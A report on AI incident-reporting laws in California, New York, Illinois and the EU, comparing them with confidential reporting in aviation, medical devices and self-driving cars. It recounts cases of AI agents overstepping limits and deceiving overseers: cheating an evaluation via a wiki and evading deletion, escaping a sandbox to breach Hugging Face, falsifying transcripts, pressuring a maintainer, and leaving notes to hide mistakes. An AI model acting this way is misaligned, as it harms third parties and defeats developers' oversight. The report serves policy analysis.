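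From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year. According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, the auditor will check whether a developer has followed its safety framework and published the required documents. Developers must give the auditor the material reasonably necessary for this, so an outsider may see information that the public does not. But the audit covers the section of the law on frameworks and published reports, not the separate section on incidents. An auditor might still examine how a company identifies incidents, because SB 315 resembles California's SB 53, which requires frameworks to cover this. The auditor would not have to check whether the company had reported every incident.

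### What the EU requires

The AI Act's duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a model above 10²⁵ operations or include one below it. Article 55 requires providers to track and document serious incidents and to report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

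A voluntary code of practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that have signed it. Companies that decline, such as Meta, must comply with the Act in another adequate way. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026.

| Serious incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | 2 days |
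| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to people's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

This list covers several events that California's definition leaves out. If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to tell the AI Office within five days but would not have to report it in California. An agent's theft of $20 million would probably count as serious harm to property under the European list. But that list has no category for a model that deceives its developer without causing harm, so the developer would have to report the log-editing model in California but perhaps not to the AI Office.

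Developers also have to explain much more in the EU. A report under the code must describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause, list corrective measures, and include any related patterns the developer found while monitoring the model. The Commission has published a template for these reports, which should make them easier to compare than free-form descriptions.

An early report will often lack some of this information, so the code requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A developer that first reported an incident on 1 March and resolved it on 1 June would send updates by 29 March, 26 April and 24 May, and a final report by 31 July. In California, a single one-paragraph report in March could be enough. The code also requires the developer to keep its documentation for at least five years.

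### Confidentiality and the right to request EU documents

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. It protects interests including trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations, public and national security, and legal proceedings. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

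The last requirement is sensible for personal data and stolen passwords, but if officials applied it to whole incident reports, nobody could study them twenty years later, even if the reasons for secrecy had disappeared.

Article 78 does not mention Regulation 1049/2001, which gives EU citizens and residents a right to request documents from the EU's institutions. The right covers documents the Commission received from companies. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court.

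The Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine public security or a person's privacy. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. If only part of a document needs protection, the Commission must release the rest. These exceptions apply only as long as the document's contents justify them, and normally for no more than 30 years, though those for privacy, commercial interests and certain sensitive documents can last longer.

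The EU's approach is much closer to legitimate confidentiality than California's blanket exemption, because the Commission has to give a reason for each refusal and a court can check it. An applicant could request every incident report that the AI Office received in 2026, without having heard of a particular incident. An Irish journalist can therefore request a Californian company's report from Brussels, even though journalists in California have no right to see what the same company told the state.

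Applicants may get little this way. In merger and state aid cases, the EU's courts have let the Commission presume that the documents in a file are confidential without examining each one. If the courts extended that presumption to AI incident files, applicants would have to rebut it to get any documents. Even 30 years is a very long wait in AI, and a report that became public in 2056 could help historians but hardly anyone who had used the model.

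### The delay for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. They must report within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. The Commission published draft guidance and a draft template for these reports in September 2025.

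The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably produce few reports before the postponed rules apply.

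The delay did not apply to general-purpose models, so until the end of 2027 the EU's AI incident reports will come mainly from the companies that build the largest models. Few will come from the many businesses that build products for hospitals, employers and schools.

### Could federal law replace the state systems?

Congress has not passed a law that requires frontier developers to report incidents, or one that overrides the state laws, but several proposals would do one or both. A bipartisan House draft from June would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). As of that month, 11 AI bills had passed committee, including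 one on incident reporting, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The federal government has also opposed state regulation without waiting for Congress. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* warns that some state laws may face challenges under Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but federal lawyers can ask a court to strike it down.

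California and New York both let their officials approve a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own, and a developer can then follow the federal rule instead. New York will still require the developer to send it a copy of each federal report, but California will not, so California could stop receiving reports once it approves a federal rule.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A developer bound by a secrecy clause in a defence contract might therefore lawfully withhold an incident report from California's officials, who would have no obvious way to find out.

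### How many countries have a reporting system

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, compared 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. At most seven (fewer than 30%) had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Gaps were particularly evident in areas including incident reporting, emergency response and learning from past incidents.

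The comparison is less reliable for confidential systems because it covers only what governments had made public. A country whose officials quietly collected good reports might score no better than one that collected none. The comparison also scores incident reporting and near-miss sharing together, so a country could require incident reporting and still score badly. Even so, an incident in most of these countries may never be reported to an official whose job is to learn from it.

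### The reporting duties side by side

A dash means that the reporting law provides nothing.

| Reporting duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public output | End of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: incidents | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; any suitable authority for imminent danger | Anonymised annual report, first due 1 January 2027 | — |
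| California: internal use | Developer assesses catastrophic risk from its own use of a model | Every three months, or the developer's own schedule | Office of Emergency Services | — | — |
| New York: incidents, from 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; any suitable authority for imminent danger | Anonymised annual report, first due 1 January 2028 | — |
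| Illinois: incidents, from 2027 | Similar to California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Annual report | — |
| EU: general-purpose models | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, then updates | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | — | No date in the AI Act; normally up to 30 years under the document access rules, sometimes longer |
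| EU: high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authorities | — | Depends on national law |

None of the American reporting duties has a provision for ending secrecy. California's internal-use summaries and both EU duties have no requirement for public output. The EU collects the most detailed reports but does not have to publish even a yearly count of them.

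## AI incidents that fall outside the legal definitions

A developer does not need an exemption to stay silent about an AI incident that falls outside the legal definition. It files nothing, and no official checks whether it read the definition correctly. Several incidents in 2026 fell outside the definitions or were borderline enough for lawyers to disagree. The public learned of some of them only because outsiders investigated.

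According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, lawmakers writing a legal definition of an AI incident choose both which types of event count and how far a risk must have turned into harm before anyone has to report it. Three of California's four categories require actual harm, so a model can do something alarming without triggering a report if nobody gets hurt.

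### A message board on a German wiki

On 24 May 2026, AI agents began posting lists of links on DseWiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI was evaluating the agents at the time. *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents used the site to share tips on cheating in the evaluation.

According to a timeline by the blogger Simon Willison, a human moderator cleared the pages on 2 June, but the activity grew. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When the moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents created backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". Apart from a last burst at the start of July, the edits stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down.

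The public learned of the incident on 4 September, more than three months after it began. Stan's *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (2026) reports that two researchers had found the edits by searching the open web. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how a team led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. Press counts of the posts range from 15,000 to 18,000.

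OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day but did not say when it had learned of it. Unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI's denial, as Nolan reports it, covered pressure from its lawyers but not from executives. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress had also written to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them said the company refused to answer.

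None of the legal categories fits the wiki well. Nobody was hurt, so in California only the category for deceiving the developer could apply. Agents that help each other cheat in tests are arguably deceiving their developer, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that this did not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web points out that a wiki full of agents' messages is not clearly either.

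### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not discover the attack until 19 July, according to Willison, and said publicly two days later that its own models were responsible.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident that occurred while OpenAI was measuring how well two models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and the test environment was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to take the answers to the test.

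Arnold and Llerena's reading of the deception category helps explain why California did not count this incident as reportable. They find room for doubt about whether the incident met each part of the definition. The models may have been deceiving OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to finish the task. The test was not designed to provoke deception, so the exception for such tests probably did not apply. The "materially increased catastrophic risk" condition was the hardest to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

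In July, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that about 1,200 agents took part, some 700 of them joined the attack, and some falsified the transcripts of their own activity. The falsified transcripts make deception much easier to argue, but they don't help show that the condition about catastrophic risk is met.

The definition also requires developers to judge an incident too early. They often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or what its behaviour implies about future risk, until someone has investigated. As Arnold and Llerena argue, incident reports are supposed to produce that information, so a law should not require developers to have it before reporting.

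### A government test that reached a real project

In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

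The institute then replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the same model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave if they thought the situation was real. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

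This incident probably would not have counted in California either, because the model deceived a stranger and the law covers deception of the developer. Other developers still learned from the investigation that a model's stated view of an action is a poor guide to whether it will take that action.

### What OpenAI reported to the EU

Both GovAI and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* state that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report about a May incident in which its agents targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Bastians and Herbosch say the agents flooded the registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI described the activity as harmless tasks and said it could not confirm that its agents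 had tried to exploit security flaws. Independent researchers made the incident public in September.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the Commission. On 7 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, and Nolan both took this to mean a report about the wiki. But the statement, as summarised in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), does not specify the event, and eleven days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Euractiv's version seems more likely, because it was later and distinguished between the incidents. Regnier may have been referring to the report on Hugging Face.

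Reporters who cover Brussels disagreed about whether a report existed. A public list showing only the event and date for each report received would have settled the question.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report any of these incidents. The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. Bastians and Herbosch find that only harm to property could plausibly fit the Hugging Face breach, and that "property" in the Act seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, then, the Act did not require a report.

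The Commission reads the definition more broadly in its guidelines, which do not bind courts. They add "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model, and give the example of a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment. Bastians and Herbosch infer that a model can be the attacker in such a breach as well as the target. On that reading, OpenAI probably did have to report the Hugging Face incident, and perhaps the RubyGems incident too, if the agents tried to steal credentials.

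A provider that is unsure whether it must report an incident still has some reason to do so. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the code of practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that a provider therefore has less to lose by reporting a borderline event. If OpenAI left RubyGems out of its report, though, these incentives were not enough in that case.

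| Incident | Who made it public | Within California's definition? | Within the EU's definition? | Reported to the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki, May to July | Outside researchers and Reuters | Probably not | Doubtful | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems, May | Outside researchers | Probably not | Disputed | No |
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | No, according to the state | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Yes |
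| UK institute's test, July | The institute and Anthropic | Probably not | Doubtful, as no harm resulted | Unknown |

### Models that the law may not cover

An event can also fall outside a reporting law because of the model involved. The AI Act applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one it never meant to release.

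A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the attack. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a report on it then had to cover the internal model as well. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting it.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. MLex (2026) reports that this exemption does not cover real-world testing, but that it is unclear how it applies to a test that was meant to be contained but was not. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt.

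California has a similar gap. SB 53 covers only models above its computing threshold. LawAI, a legal research institute that republished Bastians and Herbosch's article, notes that public data do not show whether OpenAI's internal model reached that threshold.

These gaps are worrying because they involve models that developers use internally. Arnold and Llerena expect these models to be more capable than those developers sell, and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards. Customers don't use the internal models, so they can't notice when something goes wrong.

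### OpenAI's voluntary framework

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, it said the industry needed standards for reporting this kind of behaviour. It published its own standards, a model misalignment reporting framework, on 16 September. Misalignment means an AI system acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it, so the framework can cover events that harmed nobody.

According to Fried and Sabin, any employee can flag a suspected case, and the company's safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks.

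| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

If the period runs from the day of the decision, a case that reviewers put on the fastest track on a Monday would be public by Tuesday of the following week. This is quicker than California's 15 days, and the report goes to the public instead of one state office. OpenAI also says it will favour disclosure when it is unsure how significant an incident is.

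The exception for third parties is broad, however. The wiki, RubyGems and Hugging Face all belonged to third parties, so all three incidents could have qualified for slower disclosure. OpenAI may publish an initial notice while it investigates, but it doesn't promise to, and security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details further. Some delay is justified while an outside organisation repairs a flaw, but the repair doesn't justify concealing that an incident happened.

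OpenAI published six reports with the framework. Fried and Sabin and Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, give these details:

- While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model wrote notes telling later instances of itself to hide mistakes and invent missing data. This happened in about 2% of its internal summaries.
- An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions to ignore the developer's messages into 27 of its own summaries.
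- A model used an access key that someone had left exposed online, then made up company earnings figures it could not find.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting sites, although their instructions were to use only local files.
- Models used an internal software store as a message board between training runs that were supposed to be separate.

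California probably would not have required a report on any of these six incidents, so the public learned about incidents that no law would have required OpenAI to disclose. But the earliest dated from the previous October, eleven months before publication. OpenAI also warned that the six were individual examples and not a measure of how often its models misbehave. Readers cannot tell how many cases the company chose them from.

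OpenAI alone decides which cases it leaves out. An employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leadership, but in the wiki case, some employees said that executives wanted silence. If reviewers decide against publishing a case that no law requires the company to report, outsiders cannot tell that it exists and no regulator has to see it. This report defines that as opacity, however good the reviewers' reasons. OpenAI could reduce it by publishing how many cases employees flagged and how many it withheld.

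The framework also depends on someone at the company noticing the incident. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. In a consultant's blog post, *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, Januschewsky (2026) stresses that the foundation discovered and reported this itself, and that the agents did not succeed in hacking anything. The foundation told the public before OpenAI, which may not have known or may still have been investigating.

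In October the EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. The request to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

### What Anthropic and Google have promised

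Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a timetable like OpenAI's. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios in September that the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards.

Both companies have promised to share some safety information with their competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about exploitable flaws, attempts to break into or manipulate their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A developer that learned of a dangerous flaw this way could check its own models for it.

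The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, so a case like the German wiki might not qualify. The institute also found it unclear how the companies use the agreement in practice. The agreement gives the public no way to learn what, if anything, the companies have shared.

Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's code, so they have the same duty as OpenAI to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Anthropic's published assessment of the British test is more open than the code requires, but a government institute was already going to write about that incident. The assessment is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would publish about an incident that only its own staff had seen. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies generally decide how, when and what to report.

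### The case for narrow definitions

BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies, told the European Commission that reporting should focus on serious harms, such as those that materially affect people's health or safety. Officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may miss a serious one.

The hidden mistakes in GPT-5.6 Sol's notes show that this worry is realistic. If a developer's models wrote 100,000 summaries and 2% contained such instructions, a law that treated each of those summaries as an incident would require 2,000 reports about a single fault. OpenAI described the whole pattern in one report. A law can similarly require one report for each fault, including how often it occurred.

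The cost of reporting is a fair objection only to long reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a brief notice for a wide range of events and a full investigation for a narrow range. For most events, they would let companies report periodically and wait to give details until they had dealt with the problem.

Hennis points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses, whereas the EU's code requires developers to consider them when they identify risks and revise their safety documents. Companies that follow the code should therefore already have records of their near misses, and sending a regulator a short list would take little extra work.

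Wide definitions may also cause needless alarm, but a wide duty to report need not produce more headlines, because officials can receive reports without publishing them. A headline about an AI model hiding its mistakes sounds frightening even if the model was in training and the fault was easy to correct. Many security experts told Axios that basic controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. Voluntary disclosure is more likely to mislead the public, because the most open company looks the most dangerous. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that do not.

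The most serious objection is that a duty to report incidents gives developers a reason not to look for them. Some European companies seem to keep their reported size down to avoid publishing more, and a developer could even more easily avoid having to report incidents by monitoring its models less. LawAI would deal with this by requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. That would help, although an official would have to judge which procedures were reasonable.

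### How Ireland stopped relying on labels

Irish law once had a similar problem. Some Irish companies could avoid filing accounts because they and their parents were called unlimited, even though nobody was really liable for their debts. Since the 2017 Act, the filing exemption has depended on whether there is limited liability anywhere in a company's chain of ownership.

LawAI's proposed amendments to SB 53 would make a similar change. A developer would have to report when a model evaded the developer's controls or carried out a cyberattack autonomously, or when someone gained access to the weights of an unreleased model, whether or not anyone was harmed. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including internal ones and those still in training. Reporting would no longer depend on whether a model was above the computing threshold or whether an event proved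 an increased risk of catastrophe.

The Hugging Face breach would clearly count under these rules. The wiki is less certain. If OpenAI had tried to block the agents from posting on outside websites, the agents got round its controls. If it had only told them not to post, a lawyer could argue that an instruction is not a control. An official can trace a company's liability through its owners, but there is no equivalent record of how dangerous an event was, so any list of observable events will miss some dangerous ones. LawAI therefore adds a general duty to report near misses and anything else the developer believes is important to public safety. This duty is easier to evade, because an official would have to show what the developer believed.

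Irish law requires accounts from a company that has a relevant link to a limited company on any one day of the year, so it also covers companies whose status changes during the year. The AI Act has no similarly clear rule for a model that reaches the market during an incident, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the release date because of this uncertainty, but a rule covering any model released during an incident or soon afterwards would remove the question.

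California may act fairly soon. LawAI reports that Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend a new definition that covers incidents like the Hugging Face breach. LawAI also wants the Office of Emergency Services to be able to add categories by regulation, without waiting for the legislature. Ireland's experience supports this proposal, because legislators there took 24 years to close the gap that the 1993 regulations left.

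## Confidential reporting in aviation, medicine, road safety and chemicals

Other industries have handled confidential reports long enough to show the effects of different rules. American pilots report their own mistakes to an agency that cannot punish them, and many of these reports are public. American medical device makers sent millions of reports to a database that most doctors had never heard of. Carmakers and chemical companies can withhold particular facts by claiming a business reason, and it matters a great deal whether an official checks the claim.

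### Aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended to 1,800 feet too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the airline had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which did not know what to do with the information.

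The FAA started its own reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The pilots' union said that the FAA could not also receive the reports because it can suspend a pilot's certificate. So the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The system opened in April 1976 and takes reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA handles the reports.

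1. Two analysts read the report within five working days.
2. If it describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix the problem.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
4. NASA removes everything that identifies the reporter and sends back the slip bearing the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing.
5. If the report merits full analysis, an anonymised account goes into a public database. NASA destroys the original.

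NASA asks people who submit reports for their names, which it later deletes, so that it can telephone them with questions. It could not do this if the reports were anonymous.

Reporters also get limited immunity. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace by mistake on 1 June and reports it to NASA by 11 June. If the FAA learns of the violation from a controller, it may still record a finding against the pilot, but it will not impose a fine or suspension. The immunity does not apply if the violation was deliberate, involved a crime or an accident, or showed that the pilot was not competent. It also does not apply if the FAA has found another violation by the same pilot in the previous five years.

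NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern whose direction differed between a published chart and the controllers' chart, and the FAA arranged a correction. When it had received 1.4 million reports, NASA said it had never revealed a reporter's identity.

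The contrast with the FAA's failed programme suggests that people report more readily to an agency that can't punish them. But AOPA says a senior FAA official fought for strong immunity at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the immunity rather than from changing who received the reports.

The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because both a rise and a fall can be interpreted as good news. Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. When the number recovered in 2023, NASA called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. When reports to a separate programme fell, its organisers listed better safety as a possible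 reason, but warned that employees might be taking part less (AIN, 2025).

NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents its work has prevented. Specific changes that drew on the reports provide better evidence, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. Even that evidence comes from NASA's own account of its achievements. The public database is a selection from reports that people chose to send, so researchers cannot use it to calculate how often a type of mistake happens. They also cannot check originals that NASA has destroyed.

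The European Union made reporting compulsory and protected the reporter. Under Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, pilots, controllers, engineers and certain other staff must report listed types of event within 72 hours. Their employer then has 72 hours to tell the authority. If the employer identifies a safety risk, it must send its preliminary analysis within 30 days of the original report and should normally finish the analysis within three months. Authorities keep names out of their databases. An employer may not punish someone for what they reported unless the person acted wilfully or recklessly ignored an obvious risk. A state may not bring non-criminal proceedings over an unintentional breach that it knows about only from the report.

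The European public sees less than the American public. Regulators and accident investigators can read the central database, and airlines, manufacturers and others with a recognised interest can ask for parts of it, but everyone else gets only annual reviews with anonymised totals. AI developers will report to California and New York on a similar basis, with a compulsory report to officials and an annual summary. But the AI laws place the duty to report on the company, while both aviation systems also take reports from flight crew.

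### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a public database of medical device failures called MAUDE. After a stapler locked up during an appendix removal, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the database and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, published in March 2019, explained that the FDA had let some manufacturers send their stapler reports to an internal database instead of the public one. In 2016 the internal database received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions and the public one received 84, so surgeons who checked the public database could see fewer than 1% of that year's reports.

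The arrangement, called alternative summary reporting, began as a way to save time. Larry Kessler, then an FDA official, recalled that about 15 people were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many so alike that the work was "mind-numbing". Kessler proposed that manufacturers of certain devices send a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, so that reviewers could quickly spot a new problem or a sudden rise in an old one. At first only a few devices qualified, and the FDA published the list.

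The programme then grew through individual requests. The FDA granted 108 exemptions in all, according to *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, a 2019 announcement by Shuren, the head of its device centre. Manufacturers sent about 431,000 reports this way in 2014 and 481,000 in 2017. At some point the FDA stopped publishing the list of exempt devices, and Kessler did not know why.

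The FDA created other exemptions. One let manufacturers combine injuries alleged in lawsuits, so a single public entry about pelvic mesh could cover as many as 1,175 injured patients. Another let makers of heart devices summarise deaths recorded in medical registries, and one filing covered 347 deaths. An FDA spokeswoman confirmed that the agency had set up the registry exemption without public notice.

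Most of the people this misled were experts. KFF Health News spoke to engineers who investigate device injuries for a living and had never heard of the programme. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, had not heard of it either. Freedom-of-information requests for the hidden records could take nearly two years, and people had to know the records existed before they could ask for them.

The exemption also distorted competition. The market leader, Medtronic, used it for staplers until July 2017, while its main rival, Ethicon, said it never had. A hospital comparing the two brands in MAUDE would therefore see all of Ethicon's reports but only some of Medtronic's. A former device company manager said that sales staff could print out the public record and not mention the rest.

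The FDA defended the programme by saying that it covered well-known risks, often already described on the product's label, and freed reviewers to look for new ones. That is a good reason to combine similar reports, but it doesn't explain why the public could not see the combined figures. Someone reading a label that mentions misfiring cannot tell whether a stapler misfired 84 times in a year or 10,000 times.

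In 2017 the FDA began to withdraw exemptions and required the remaining companies to publish the number of events in each summary. KFF Health News reported that the FDA still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports through the programme in the first nine months of 2018. In June 2019, three months after the investigation, the FDA ended the programme, revoked the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions and released two decades of data. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists that had exposed the same practice among makers of breast implants, put the number of released reports at more than six million.

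The FDA also reviewed stapler safety soon after the investigation appeared. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA shutters its alternative device report database*, the review linked staplers to 366 deaths, more than 9,000 serious injuries and 32,000 malfunctions. In 2021 the FDA placed staplers under stricter control. It had held reports of stapler failures for nearly twenty years, and one of its officials had written about the injuries in 2004. The timing suggests that publicity prompted the agency to act when its private files had not, though it may have had other reasons.

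Manufacturers can still report some malfunctions in quarterly summaries, which saves FDA staff time, as Kessler wanted. The summaries are now public, and companies may not use them to report deaths or serious injuries.

Removing an exemption can also mislead people. Medtronic's public reports about surgical staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018. A reader unaware that the rules had changed might have concluded that the staples had become eleven times as dangerous.

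### Crashes of automated cars

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report crashes of cars that were driving themselves or helping a driver to steer and control speed. The current version of the requirement, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts until April 2028.

A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck. For self-driving cars, companies must also report within five days any crash that led to a tow, and must report less serious crashes once a month. A company that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. Consumer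 Reports, a consumer organisation, points out that the 2025 version no longer requires companies to report a driver-assistance crash in which the car merely needed towing.

NHTSA publishes most of each report, and a company can claim confidentiality for only three fields:

- the version of the automation system
- whether the car was in conditions that the system was designed for
- the narrative, a written description of the crash.

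To claim confidentiality, the company ticks a box and puts brackets around the exact words in the narrative that it wants to withhold. It must also send NHTSA's lawyers a justification and a complete copy. NHTSA's staff can read everything, and a notice in the public version shows where words have been removed. The weak point is the check on these claims, because under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* the agency keeps the words secret until its chief counsel rules, and the order sets no deadline for a ruling.

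Companies have used the same rule very differently. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla withholds all three fields on nearly all of its driver-assistance reports, which number almost 4,000 and make up about 85% of the industry's total. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their narratives. If crash narratives revealed valuable secrets, those four companies would probably withhold theirs too. Torque News reported that Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Congress in 2023 that the redactions "may not be limited" to confidential business information.

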